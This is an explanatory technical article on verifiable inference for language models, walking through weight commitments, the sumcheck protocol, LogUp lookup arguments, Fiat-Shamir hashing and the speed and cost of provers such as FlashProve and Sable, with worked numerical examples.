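# Verifiable inference for AI systems: how far proof generation speed limits practical use

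## What a proof of inference shows and how its speed is measured

Inference means running a trained AI model, and verifiable inference means doing so in a way that lets someone else check that the stated model produced the stated output. One way to do this is for the company running the model to attach a cryptographic proof to an output. The proof is a file showing that the output came from a particular set of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that distinguish one model from another. Anyone can check the file on an ordinary computer, usually in less than a minute. Producing it takes far more computing time than running the model, which has kept the method out of everyday use.

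### Why readers cannot tell which model wrote a reply

Most people use large language models through a hosted service, where they can't see how the company's servers turn their prompt into a reply. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists changes that a provider could make to this process without telling anyone. The provider could switch to a smaller model when the servers are busy, store the weights at lower precision than advertised, skip some of the model's layers, drop the early part of a long conversation, allow less hidden reasoning, or return a stored answer to a similar question. Each of these changes saves money, and users can't detect them from the text alone if the provider makes them only occasionally.

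Parties other than the provider could also swap the model or alter its output. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), which announced a prototype proof system named FlashProve, mentions routing services, which send each request to one of several models and could secretly pick a cheaper one, and attackers who tamper with the text on its way out. Outside evaluators cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets, as Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Regulators, if they approved only some models, would want to know that a company's chips serve only those. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that this use is among Anthropic's aims.

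A signed receipt from the provider would not settle any of this because, as Song remarks, it comes from the party whose cheating is in question. Other checks include secure chips, repeat runs by third parties and statistical fingerprints of the computation. These require trust in a chip maker, access to the weights or an honest second provider, none of which a cryptographic proof requires.

### Tokens, prefill and decode

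A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes a sequence of tokens through a stack of layers, which consist mostly of matrix multiplications with the weights, and produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software then picks the token with the highest score (greedy decoding) or draws one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn (sampling). In sampling, a number called the seed determines the random draws. The software adds the new token to the sequence and repeats the procedure until it picks a special stop token or the reply reaches its maximum length.

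Engineers divide this work into two phases. Prefill processes all the tokens of an existing text, such as the prompt, together in one pass. Decode generates new tokens one after another, because each depends on the one before. Decode uses graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most large models run, much less efficiently. A prover can avoid decode because the reply already exists when it starts, so it can treat prompt and reply as one known text. According to Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, FlashProve works this way, proving requests after the fact much as a server would prefill them.

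### The four steps of a proof system

A proof system has a prover, who runs the model and produces the proof, and a verifier, who checks the proof. For a hosted model, the provider is the prover. The verifier can be the customer, an auditor, or anyone they forward the reply to.

The provider first computes and publishes a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint that prevents anyone from changing them later without detection. Two recent provers, FlashProve and the one Solberg (2026) describes in *Sable*, do this with a hash function, which turns any data into a short string. Nobody knows how to find two inputs that give the same string. The provider encodes the weights, hashes the pieces, and then hashes the results together in pairs, building a tree until only a few strings are left at the top. If a single weight changes, so do the strings at the top. The provider can later "open"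 the commitment, which means proving that a claimed value agrees with the data behind the fingerprint. It needs to commit only once per model.

Then it runs the model. The customer sends a prompt, in some designs with a random number the customer chooses, and gets a reply.

In the third step, the provider generates the proof, which takes nearly all the computation. The prover recomputes every intermediate value between prompt and reply. It also commits to these values and shows that each matrix product is correct, each non-linear function has the right result for its input, and the final scores lead to the tokens in the reply. Openings of the first commitment tie the calculation to the published weights.

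Last, the verifier runs a small program that takes the fingerprint, prompt, reply and proof as input and accepts or rejects the proof. The program needs neither a GPU nor the model's weights.

The provider therefore holds everything, including the weights and all the intermediate values. The verifier holds the two texts, the fingerprint and the proof, and learns that the claim about them is true. If the fingerprint arrived with the reply, a dishonest provider could run the cheap model and send that model's fingerprint, and the proof would pass. To prevent this, Solberg has the verifier take the fingerprint from a public registry, along with a digest of the other constants that define the model. The verifier also converts the text into tokens itself and chooses its own random number.

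### The claim, stated formally

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe the general aim as a certificate that Output = Program(Input). For a language model, Solberg writes the claim as

y = F(W, x, r)

where y is the reply, W the weights, x the prompt and r the sampling seed. F is the whole procedure that turns the other three into a reply, including the rule for picking tokens and the rule for stopping. A verifier never sees W, only a commitment C. What the prover establishes is therefore that C is a commitment to some weights W, and that y = F(W, x, r) for those weights. Written out by token, the t-th token of y must be the one that F picks, with randomness derived from r, from the scores it computes for x followed by the first t − 1 tokens of y.

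If the provider could choose the seed r freely, it could try a thousand seeds and return whichever reply it preferred, and all thousand replies would satisfy the equation. Sable prevents this by making the seed a hash of the customer's random number, the commitment, the prompt and the decoding settings. The provider could still refuse to answer until it gets a seed it likes, so Solberg suggests that customers count refusals, or send their random number only once the provider is bound to answer. The stopping rule has a similar purpose. Without it, every beginning of a valid reply would also be valid, and the provider could save money by stopping early.

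F also has to be exact. Models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation, so the result varies slightly with the order of the additions and with how many requests the server handles together. A slight difference can change one token, and then every token after it. Sable and FlashProve avoid this by proving an integer model, a version of the original that uses only whole-number arithmetic. The guarantee covers only that version, so how closely its answers match the original's has to be measured separately.

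Not every system proves the full equation. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof under the default settings checks only one token, the highest-scoring one after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than greedy choice, and neither setting checks sampling. A reply that the server cut short would pass as a shorter reply. When comparing two systems that offer a "proof of inference", it is useful to check which equation each one proves.

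### Finite fields, witnesses, soundness and zero knowledge

Proofs use arithmetic in a finite field, which here means whole numbers modulo a prime. Modulo 7, for instance, 5 + 4 is 2, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2. There is no rounding, and every number except zero has an inverse, so division works. Real systems use much larger primes. Sable's is 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, or about 2.1 billion, so each number fits in a 32-bit machine word.

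The witness consists of the intermediate values that the prover must account for. As Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, the prover writes the computation as a set of algebraic constraints over the field, then convinces the verifier that it knows a witness that satisfies all of them. A matrix multiplication becomes many multiply-and-add constraints, and a function such as an exponential becomes a lookup in a table of permitted input-output pairs. Witnesses are large; for one text of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion parameters (individual weights), Solberg counts about 600 billion committed numbers.

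Soundness is the guarantee that a false statement passes the check only with negligible probability. The verifier cannot check all 600 billion numbers, so the protocol tests the prover's claims at random points, chosen so that a false claim fails at almost all of them. In a non-interactive proof, the verifier cannot choose the points, so the prover derives them by hashing its own earlier messages. The prover cannot know the points before committing to those messages, but it can alter a message and try again as often as it likes, so the chance that any one attempt at cheating succeeds must be tiny. Solberg puts this chance at 2⁻¹⁰³ for Sable. A cheating prover that could compute 2⁶⁰ hashes, roughly a billion billion, would then get a false proof accepted with a probability of at most 2⁻⁴³, about one in nine trillion.

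Those odds apply to the protocol as written, and a bug in the checking program could invalidate them. FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean (a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof), and the code that runs. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic's team does not promise that all three agree, and someone still has to read the formal statements by hand to check.

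A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing except that the statement is true, which here means it reveals nothing about the weights. Not every short proof has this property, though people often use "ZK" loosely for any short proof, a usage that Allen and colleagues correct. Each Sable proof, for example, exposes a small random part of the encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct every weight in the model. This is harmless if the weights are public, but a company that keeps its weights secret needs a zero-knowledge proof. If that proof is also short and non-interactive, meaning that anyone can check it without talking to the prover, cryptographers call it a zkSNARK. FlashProve produces zkSNARKs.

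### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that a reply came from the committed model, but not that the reply is true or that the model is safe. A reply that cites an invented court case can still have a valid proof, and so can a reply from a model with a dangerous flaw. A proof can, however, link a reply to an earlier evaluation, because if an evaluator examined weights with fingerprint C and a reply comes with a valid proof for C, the reply came from the weights that the evaluator examined.

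The proof also does not rule out that another model ran elsewhere. Song, whose proposed system comes from outside Anthropic despite its name, says the proof shows that the provider holds a record of a correct computation, not which GPU did what. A provider could write the reply with a cheap model first and run the committed one afterwards, but it would gain little because the second run costs at least as much as honest service. Replies without any proof are a more serious gap. If a company proved one reply in a hundred, those proofs would not show what it served in the other ninety-nine, unless somebody else chose which replies it had to prove.

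If the model used information from a website or another program, the proof covers what the model did with that information but not whether the information was correct. Many providers put hidden instructions before the customer's prompt. In Sable, the verifier must see the complete token sequence, so a proof over a sequence with a hidden beginning counts as a proof of a different statement and fails. Song's design instead lets the provider commit to its hidden instructions in advance and keep them secret.

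### Measures of speed and cost

Proving overhead is the computing time spent on the proof divided by the computing time spent running the model, with both measured in the same unit, normally GPU-seconds. If one GPU takes 80 seconds to prove what eight GPUs ran in one second, the overhead is 80 divided by 8, or 10. Proving throughput is the number of tokens that proofs cover per second on stated hardware, typically counting both prompt and reply tokens. The delay is the time from when the reply is finished until its proof is ready.

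Four more quantities decide whether a system is usable. Proof size is how much data the verifier has to download and store. Checking time is how long the verifier's program runs. Set-up time is how long it takes to commit to the weights, which is done once. Memory matters on both the GPU and its host computer, because too little can make a proof impossible, while a slow processor would only delay it. For a request of 1,024 tokens, Pogorelec reports that FlashProve produces a proof of about 19 MB, which takes about 20 seconds to check, and uses roughly 290 GB of host memory alongside one 80 GB GPU. Set-up takes about 39 minutes but serves some 16 million requests, or less than a thousandth of a second per request.

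Throughput and delay are easy to confuse because each determines the other when a machine proves one request at a time. When a prover works in batches, throughput can rise even as delay increases. For example, a hypothetical prover runs on one GPU and handles requests of 1,000 tokens, each of which the model can process in 0.1 GPU-seconds without a proof. Some of the proving work, such as moving the weights onto the GPU, is done once per batch, so proving twenty requests together takes only four times as long as proving one.

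| | One request | Batch of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens covered | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Time until the proofs are ready | 50 s | 200 s |
| Proving throughput | 20 tokens/s | 100 tokens/s |
| GPU time per request | 50 s | 10 s |
| Proving overhead | 500 | 100 |

Batching raises this prover's throughput fivefold but makes each customer wait four times as long. A request that arrives just after a batch has started must wait for that batch to finish before its own can begin, so its proof may take close to 400 seconds. Buying nine more GPUs and running a separate batch on each would raise throughput to 1,000 tokens per second, but each batch would still take 200 seconds.

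Actual provers behave in much the same way. Razzaq gives FlashProve's throughput as 17 tokens per second for single requests and 111 for batches of 24, with each batch taking nearly four minutes. Sable needs 92.5 seconds for one text of 4,096 tokens and 253 seconds for four. Batching in Sable has another drawback, because whoever checks the proof sees values from all the texts in it. Solberg would therefore batch requests only if they come from the same customer, or if the verifier is an auditor entitled to see them all.

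## Proving matrix multiplication with the sumcheck protocol

Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, and it is also the part that takes the least computation to prove. In Qwen2.5-32B, one of the models that Sable covers, each of the 64 layers has a weight matrix that turns 5,120 numbers per token into 27,648, according to the dimensions that Solberg lists. Each output takes 5,120 multiplications, and the model then applies a single non-linear function to it. A prover that accounted for every multiplication separately would have to handle 142 million per token for just one such matrix.

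In the sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund and colleagues published in 1992, the verifier tests one random combination of all the entries in the matrix product. Proving that this combination is correct takes the prover far less work than computing the product. Xia and colleagues find that most provers for large models use sumcheck.

### The multilinear extension of a matrix

Take two small matrices, with rows and columns numbered from 0:

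A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

The multilinear extension of a matrix is a formula that gives the matrix's entries when the row and column numbers go in, and that also accepts any other numbers. "Multilinear" means that the formula contains no square or higher power of any variable. Exactly one such formula fits each matrix. For A and B, the formulas are

A(r, k) = 1 + 2r + k

B(k, s) = 5 + 2k + s

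With r = 1 and k = 0, the first formula gives 3, the lower left entry of A. With r = 2 it gives 5 + k, so "row 2", which A does not have, is (5, 6). This row is −1 times row 0 plus 2 times row 1. In general, row r is (1 − r) times row 0 plus r times row 1, and columns work the same way.

Larger matrices need more variables. Writing the row numbers of a 4,096-row matrix in binary takes 12 bits, and each bit becomes a variable, so r is a list of 12 numbers. The weight of each row in the blend is a product of 12 factors. The j-th factor is rⱼ if the row's j-th bit is 1, and 1 − rⱼ if it is 0. This works only for sizes that are powers of two, so provers pad other sizes with zeros. DeepProve, a sumcheck-based prover for small language models, pads along the length of the text, according to *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026).

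For a product C = AB, the three extensions satisfy

C(r, s) = Σₖ A(r, k) · B(k, s)

where k runs over the real column numbers of A, here 0 and 1. If r and s are also real row and column numbers, this is just the definition of matrix multiplication. As Thaler (2013), in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, shows, it holds for all other values of r and s too. Both sides are multilinear in r and s, both give the right value at every entry of C, and only one multilinear formula can do that. In the example, C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]], and both sides equal 19 + 24r + 3s + 4rs.

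Changing any entry of C changes this polynomial. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, two different polynomials of total degree d agree on at most d/|F| of all points, where |F| is the number of elements in the finite field. One random point is therefore enough to test the whole matrix when |F| is much larger than d.

### One round of sumcheck

Suppose the prover sends C and claims that C = AB. All arithmetic is modulo a large prime, but the numbers here are too small for this to matter. The verifier picks a random point, say (2, 3), and computes C(2, 3) = 19 + 48 + 9 + 24 = 100 from the matrix it received.

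If C is right, A and B must give the same number. Row 2 of A is (5, 6), and column 3 of B is 8 + 2k, or (8, 10). The sum is 5 · 8 + 6 · 10 = 40 + 60 = 100, which matches the value from C. The verifier could easily compute a sum of two terms itself, but when there are thousands of terms, built from matrices with millions of entries, it leaves the work to the prover and checks the result as follows.

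The prover puts a variable X in place of the column number k and forms the round polynomial

g(X) = A(2, X) · B(X, 3) = (5 + X)(8 + 2X)

Three values determine a polynomial of degree 2, so the prover sends g(0) = 40, g(1) = 60 and g(2) = 84. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 100. To test whether the prover sent the true g, it picks another random number, say X = 4, and works out from the three values that g(4) should be 144. Then it computes A(2, 4) = 9 and B(4, 3) = 16 from the two formulas. Their product is also 144, so the verifier accepts.

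Longer sums need more rounds. If the blended row and column had four entries each, say (5, 6, 7, 8) and (8, 10, 9, 12), the claimed sum would be 259. The column number now has two bits, and the prover starts with the one that separates the first half of each list from the second half. It sends g₁(0) = 5 · 8 + 6 · 10 = 100, g₁(1) = 7 · 9 + 8 · 12 = 159, and g₁(2) = 230. The first two add up to 259, as claimed. Say the verifier picks 2. The prover then blends the two halves of each list, as it did with the rows of A, and gets (9, 10) and (10, 14). The remaining claim, 9 · 10 + 10 · 14 = 230, has only two terms, so the round described above is enough to check it.

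Every round halves the lists, so a sum of n terms takes log₂ n rounds, or 12 rounds for n = 4,096. In round j, the prover sends three values of a polynomial gⱼ. The verifier checks that gⱼ(0) + gⱼ(1) equals the previous polynomial at the previous random number, then replies with a new random number. After the last round, it compares the last polynomial with A and B at one point each. Over 12 rounds, the prover sends 36 numbers.

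### How a false product fails

Suppose the prover changes the lower right entry of C from 50 to 51. That entry has weight 2 · 3 = 6 at the point (2, 3), so the verifier computes C(2, 3) = 106 instead of 100. If the prover then sends the true g, its values at 0 and 1 add up to 100, not 106, so the verifier rejects immediately.

To have any chance of passing, the prover must also send a false polynomial, for example one with the values 46, 60 and 84. The first check passes because 46 + 60 = 106. But these three values define the polynomial 46 + 9X + 5X², which equals 162 at X = 4. The verifier rejects because A(2, 4) · B(4, 3) is still 144.

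The prover's false polynomial would have gone undetected if the verifier had picked X = 1 or X = 2, because it differs from the true one by 3(X − 1)(X − 2), which is zero at exactly those points. No other false polynomial would have given the prover better odds, because two distinct polynomials of degree 2 can agree at no more than two points. In a field with |F| elements, a false polynomial therefore passes the round with a probability of at most 2/|F|.

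Over several rounds these chances add up, and the soundness error of sumcheck is at most

number of rounds × degree ÷ |F|

For n = 4,096, this is (12 × 2)/|F| = 24/|F|. The false C also has a chance of at most 24/|F| of matching the true one at the verifier's first random point. Thaler uses a field of 2⁶¹ − 1 elements, so the total, 48/|F|, is about one in 48 quadrillion.

Newer provers tend to use smaller fields because computers handle short numbers faster. In Sable's field of 2.1 billion elements, a cheating prover's total chance of success would be one in 44 million, which is too high when the prover can try repeatedly. Solberg therefore keeps the model's values in the small field but draws the random numbers for sumcheck from a bigger one with about 2¹²⁴ elements. Each element of the bigger field consists of four elements of the small one, much as a complex number consists of two real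 numbers.

### Operation counts and measured times

Multiplying two n × n matrices, A and B, in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. To prove the result, the prover combines the rows of A into one row and the columns of B into one column. Each of these steps takes about n² multiplications, one per matrix entry. The sumcheck rounds then work on lists that start at n numbers and halve in length each round, which adds only about 5n multiplications. For n = 4,096, computing the product takes 68.7 billion multiplications and proving it takes about 33.6 million, or roughly one for every 2,000.

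Thaler states the result more generally. If some algorithm multiplies the matrices in time T(n), the prover needs T(n) plus a term proportional to n². It doesn't matter how the prover finds C, so it can use the fastest software available. Thaler also timed an implementation that ran on a single processor thread:

| n | Multiplications in the product | Extra for the proof | Time for the product | Extra time for the proof |
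|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.07 billion | 2.1 million | 2.17 s | 0.03 s |
| 2,048 | 8.59 billion | 8.4 million | 18.23 s | 0.13 s |
| 4,096 | 68.7 billion | 33.6 million | not measured | not measured |

When n doubles, the time to compute the product grows about eightfold and the extra time to prove it grows about fourfold. If this trend continues, at n = 4,096 the product would take around 150 seconds and the proof around half a second.

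The proof's measured speed advantage is smaller than its advantage in operation count. At n = 2,048, the product has about 1,000 times as many multiplications as the proof but took only 140 times as long. One reason is that the product used ordinary integers, while the proof used field arithmetic, which is slower. Computing the same product in the field took 73.65 seconds, four times as long. This gap is wider on the chips that run language models because, as Xia and colleagues explain, these chips have special units for multiplying matrices of 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, and provers did not use them until very recently.

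How much work the proof adds relative to the computation also depends on the shape of the matrices. If m tokens pass through a weight matrix with k inputs and n outputs, computing the product takes m · k · n multiplications and proving it takes about mk + kn. For 1,024 tokens and the Qwen matrix with 5,120 inputs and 27,648 outputs, the product takes 145 billion multiplications and the proof 147 million. For a single token, each takes about 142 million. Almost all of the prover's work is blending the weight matrix, which it has to do once regardless of the number of tokens, so the proof adds relatively little work only when it covers many tokens.

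With thousands of tokens, matrix products make up very little of the proving work. Solberg reports that commitments, lookups and the checks on individual values account for almost all of it in Sable.

### Chaining claims from output to input

At the end of the worked example, the verifier computed A(2, 4) and B(4, 3) itself, which required both matrices. In Thaler's tests at n = 2,048, the verifier spent 2.89 seconds, mostly on reading the matrices. Someone checking a language model has neither the weights in B nor the activations in A (the intermediate values that one layer passes to the next).

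The prover instead states both values, A(2, 4) = 9 and B(4, 3) = 16, and then justifies them. B holds the weights, so the prover justifies its value by opening the commitment to the weights that it published in advance. A holds the activations, which are the output of an earlier step. If A is the product of two other matrices D and E, then "A(2, 4) = 9" is the same type of claim as "C(2, 3) = 100", and another sumcheck reduces it to one claim about D and one about E.

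Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum built a general protocol on this principle, called GKR after their initials. It starts from the output and turns a claim about each layer into a claim about the layer before it, until only a claim about the input is left. The verifier knows the input, so it checks that claim directly. In a transformer, non-linear functions come between the matrix products, and a lookup argument turns a claim about each function's output into a claim about its input.

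Sometimes several steps use the same matrix. A transformer, for instance, multiplies the same activations by three weight matrices to get the queries, keys and values for its attention step, in which each token draws on earlier ones. This leaves the prover with several claims about the activations at different points. Thaler describes how to merge two claims by drawing a line through their points, which avoids a separate chain of proofs for each. Suppose the claims are A(2, 4) = 9 and A(0, 1) = 2. The points on the line are (2 − 2t, 4 − 3t), and the prover sends a formula for the values of A along it, here 9 − 7t. The verifier checks that this gives 9 at t = 0 and 2 at t = 1, picks a random t, say 3, and continues with the single claim A(−4, −5) = −12.

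In this way, the prover never has to send the intermediate matrices, whereas an older check by Rūsiņš Freivalds requires them. To test whether AB = C, the verifier picks a random list of numbers x and compares A(Bx) with Cx. For a single product, this is better than sumcheck because the prover only has to compute C. But for a chain of ten products of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the prover would have to send all ten results, or 168 million numbers. With sumcheck, it sends only the last result, which is about 17 million numbers, plus several hundred other numbers.

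The low overhead extends to whole networks. *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that proves M operations on n × n matrices in time proportional to Mn², while the proof size and checking time grow only with the logarithm of Mn.

Working backward complicates memory use because the model computes its layers from first to last, but the proof needs them from last to first. The prover must either store every intermediate value or recompute it. Solberg chose to recompute, so Sable goes through the model twice and never holds the witness of more than one layer.

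### Random numbers from a hash function

In the protocol described so far, the verifier supplies a random number in every round. A proof in Sable needs about a million such numbers, and if each required a 10-millisecond network exchange, the exchanges alone would take almost three hours. The proof would also convince only the verifier who took part, because nobody else could be sure the numbers were random.

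Provers avoid both problems by hashing their own earlier messages to get the numbers. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published this technique, called the Fiat–Shamir method, in 1986. In sumcheck, the prover hashes after every round, and anyone who checks the proof repeats the hashes to recover the same numbers.

This is secure only if the prover has to hash each claim to get the point that tests it. In the worked example, the four entries of C have the weights 2, −3, −4 and 6 at the point (2, 3). If the prover had this point before fixing C, it could raise the first entry from 19 to 22 and the second from 22 to 24. The changes would cancel, because 2 · 3 − 3 · 2 = 0, so C(2, 3) would still be 100 and the false matrix [[22, 24], [43, 50]] would pass every later check. If the prover has to hash C to get the point, any change to C leads to a different, unpredictable point, where the errors cancel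 only by luck.

Hashing also forces the prover to work in sequence, since no round can start until the previous one has been hashed. When the lists are short, a GPU may spend more time waiting for the next random number than computing. To shorten the wait, Solberg runs the hash function on the GPU, so the prover doesn't have to communicate with the host computer between rounds. Sable also arranges the hashing so that each new random number normally takes one hash call, however long the proof already is.

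### Compiling the network into a general circuit

A prover can also break the whole model down into elementary steps instead of treating a matrix product as a single object. ZKML and EZKL, two widely cited tools, do this by translating a neural network into a circuit for Halo2, a general-purpose proof system. A circuit here is the full list of constraints for a computation. *JSTprove* (Gold, Freiberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that ZKML starts from models in Google's TensorFlow software, and EZKL from models in ONNX, a common file format for neural networks. It also notes that EZKL benefits from Halo2's existing tools and security audits, and that developers can use EZKL without knowing much cryptography.

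A plain circuit needs a separate constraint for every multiplication. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) states that multiplying an a × n matrix by an n × b matrix takes a number of constraints proportional to a · n · b. For 1,024 tokens and the Qwen matrix above, this comes to about 145 billion constraints, whereas sumcheck needs 147 million multiplications.

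Thaler compared gate-by-gate proving with a dedicated matrix protocol from the same family. For 512 × 512 matrices, evaluating the multiplication circuit took 6.07 seconds without a proof, and proving it gate by gate with an improved version of GKR took 37.85 seconds. A shortcut for the additions reduced the proving time to 22.98 seconds. The dedicated protocol added only 0.03 seconds to the multiplication of 1024 × 1024 matrices. The gate-by-gate prover also had to store a value for each of the n³ multiplications, and Thaler expected such provers to run out of memory long before proving time became the limit.

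Circuits can, however, also test a product at a random point. Wang's system, which proves a version of the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3, picks a number z and multiplies each entry of the product by a different power of z. In the worked example with z = 2, the weighted sum of C is 19 + 2 · 22 + 4 · 43 + 8 · 50 = 635. The prover gets the same number by weighting the rows of A and the columns of B before multiplying them, since 13 · 17 + 18 · 23 = 635. This reduces the number of constraints to about an + nb, which is comparable to sumcheck.

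Wang adds that the part of the proof about the weights can be reused for later inputs. But those weighted sums depend on z, so reusing them means reusing z. A prover that knows z before it fixes the output could make its errors cancel, as with the point (2, 3), and a system that reuses such proofs has to prevent this.

### Exploiting weights that never change

A model's weights stay the same for millions of requests, and some designs use this to further reduce the work of proving matrix products. *Bionetta* (2025) writes the weights into the circuit as constants. Each constraint requires one weighted sum times another to equal a third, and multiplying an activation by a known weight inside these sums adds no constraint. New weights require a new circuit, and the method does not help with the products inside attention, where the model multiplies activations by other activations.

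Verifiers can also exploit fixed weights. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the multiplication of a weight matrix M by the activations x of a single token, where sumcheck saves no work. The plain Freivalds check doesn't help either, because combining all the rows of M at random takes as much work as computing Mx. Combining only a few rows would take less work, but would probably miss an error in a single entry of the result.

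Merbaum and colleagues encode M once, in advance, with an error-correcting code. The code spreads every row over many positions, so one wrong entry in the result affects a large share of them. A client can then check a few random positions and still catch the error with high probability. The client's work grows with the length and width of the matrix rather than with their product, and the server does almost nothing beyond the multiplication. For matrices up to 4,096 wide, they measured speeds up to 195 times faster than sumcheck combined with a commitment scheme. That comparison is for one matrix and one vector, the least favourable case for sumcheck.

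In return, Maverick gives up much of what a proof of inference offers. The client receives the result of every matrix product and computes attention, normalization and the other non-linear steps itself. The method also requires public weights, so it suits people who rent computing power to run an open model, but a company could not use it to prove anything about a model whose weights it keeps secret.

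## Proving non-linear operations in integer arithmetic

Sumcheck works well on matrix products because they are sums of products, but a transformer layer also contains other operations. Softmax uses exponentials to turn attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Normalization divides a token's activations by their root mean square, which keeps them at a similar size from layer to layer. Each layer also applies an activation function between matrix products, in many models a smooth curve called SiLU.

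A finite field has only addition, multiplication and their inverses, so it has no exponential function. Many provers for language models therefore write the values of each non-linear function into a table in advance, then use a lookup argument to prove that every input-output pair in the calculation appears in the table.

A lookup table can hold only a limited number of inputs, so the model's numbers must be integers within a fixed range. The proof therefore covers an integer version of the model instead of the original, and the two will almost never generate the same long reply.

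### Softmax with a four-entry table

Suppose a token's attention scores for four tokens are 5, 3, 2 and 3. Softmax subtracts each score from the largest one, which gives the differences 0, 2, 3 and 2, and then applies a decaying exponential. A prover could store the exponential 8 · 2⁻ˣ in this table:

| Difference x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The four values are 8, 2, 1 and 2. They add up to 13, so the attention weights are 8/13, 2/13, 1/13 and 2/13.

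The table also helps to prove that 5 is the largest score. If the prover claimed 4, the first difference would be −1, which is not in the table. To rule out claims that are too high, the prover has to name the position of a score that equals the claimed maximum.

Sable follows the same steps with a table of 8.4 million differences, plus a table of reciprocals for the final division. For normalization, it scales the sum of squares by a power of four to bring it between 16,384 and 65,535, then looks up the inverse square root in a table of 49,152 entries. The scaling lets one small table cover sums of very different sizes, and it is easy to undo because the square root of a power of four is a power of two. SiLU takes a single lookup per value.

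### The LogUp identity

LogUp, which Ulrich Haböck published in 2022, turns a large number of lookups into one equation between two sums. It begins by merging each pair into a single number, value + βx, where β is random. With β = 6, the table entries become 8, 10, 14 and 19, and the four lookups in the softmax example, called queries, become 8, 14, 19 and 14. If every query is in the table, then

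Σ 1/(X − query) = Σ m/(X − table entry)

for all X, where m is the number of times that a table entry occurs among the queries. Here the counts are 1, 0, 2 and 1. The prover commits to the input-output pairs and the counts, and the verifier tests the equation at a random X, say 24:

1/16 + 1/10 + 1/5 + 1/10 = 0.4625

1/16 + 0/14 + 2/10 + 1/5 = 0.4625

A real prover uses inverses modulo a prime instead of decimals.

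Suppose the prover wants to give the third token more attention and claims that a difference of 3 has the value 4 instead of 1. The merged number is then 4 + 18 = 22, which adds 1/2 to the left side instead of 1/5, bringing it to 0.7625. The prover can't choose counts to make the right side match at X, because it has to fix them before it knows X. The two formulas differ whatever the counts are, because only the left side has a term that becomes infinite at X = 22.

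Two different formulas of this kind can agree at no more points than about the number of queries plus the number of table entries. Solberg calculates that a false lookup in Sable passes with a probability of about 2⁻⁹³ per attempt, and the prover must solve a puzzle that takes about 2,000 hashes for each attempt.

The prover must not know β in advance either. With β = 6, the false pair (1, 8) and the true pair (2, 2) both merge to 14, so a prover that knew β could pass off the false pair as the true one.

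LogUp also requires the number of lookups to be smaller than p, the number of elements in the field, and proofs for long texts can exceed this limit. If the same false query appears p times, it adds p/(X − query) to the left side. Since p equals zero in that field, the false queries vanish from the sum. For a text of 16,384 tokens, Sable's proof of Qwen2.5-32B makes 720 billion lookups, more than 300 times its prime. Solberg therefore splits them into 726 groups of at most 2³⁰ lookups and gives each group its own counts.

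### How the cost grows with lookups and table size

The prover avoids division by storing each fraction as a numerator and a denominator and adding the fractions in pairs. In the example, 1/16 + 1/10 becomes 26/160, and 1/5 + 1/10 becomes 15/50. Adding these gives 3,700/8,000, or 0.4625. The GKR protocol then checks this tree of additions from the total back to the individual queries. A tree over N queries has N − 1 additions, so the work grows in proportion to N.

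The table needs a similar tree with one fraction per row, but only once per proof. Sable combines all its tables into one with 67 million rows. A proof for 4,096 tokens requires about 108 billion lookups, or 1,600 per row, so the table's tree is a tiny part of the work. A proof for a single token would require about 26 million lookups, and the table's tree would be larger than the tree for the lookups. As with matrix products, proving many tokens together spreads the fixed work across them.

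Each group of lookups also needs a count for every row of the table. At 4,096 tokens there are 103 groups, so the prover commits to almost 7 billion counts, in addition to 83 billion intermediate values from the model.

Adding one bit of precision to a function's input doubles the size of its lookup table. This is manageable for functions with one input, but a table for two 16-bit inputs would need 4.3 billion rows. Provers therefore break operations such as softmax into steps that each look up a single number.

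The number of exponentials in softmax grows faster than the length of the text, because every token has a score for each earlier token. Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers with 40 attention heads each, and each head computes its own scores. The model therefore computes about 21 billion exponentials for 4,096 tokens, which account for a fifth of all the lookups, and about 344 billion for 16,384 tokens, which account for almost half.

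### Why floating-point results vary

A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of leading digits and rounds off the rest. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives a different result, because 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. BF16, the 16-bit format in which developers release many large models, keeps only eight binary digits, equivalent to between two and three decimal digits. GPUs usually add up products in a longer format, which also rounds.

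A GPU splits a long sum among many parallel threads. The split depends on the kernel, the small program that carries out the operation, and on the number of requests in the batch. In some kernels, the order of the additions also depends on how the chip schedules its threads, as Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang explain in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

A proof requires exactly one correct output for each input. Integer addition gives the same total in any order, so an integer model meets this requirement on any hardware. Solberg wrote a program that derives an integer model from a published 16-bit model. It rounds each weight to a whole number between −127 and 127 and stores a power-of-two scale for each column of a weight matrix. It treats the inputs to each matrix product the same way, with one scale per token. Neither scale changes during a sum, so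 the GPU can add integers and apply both scales at the end.

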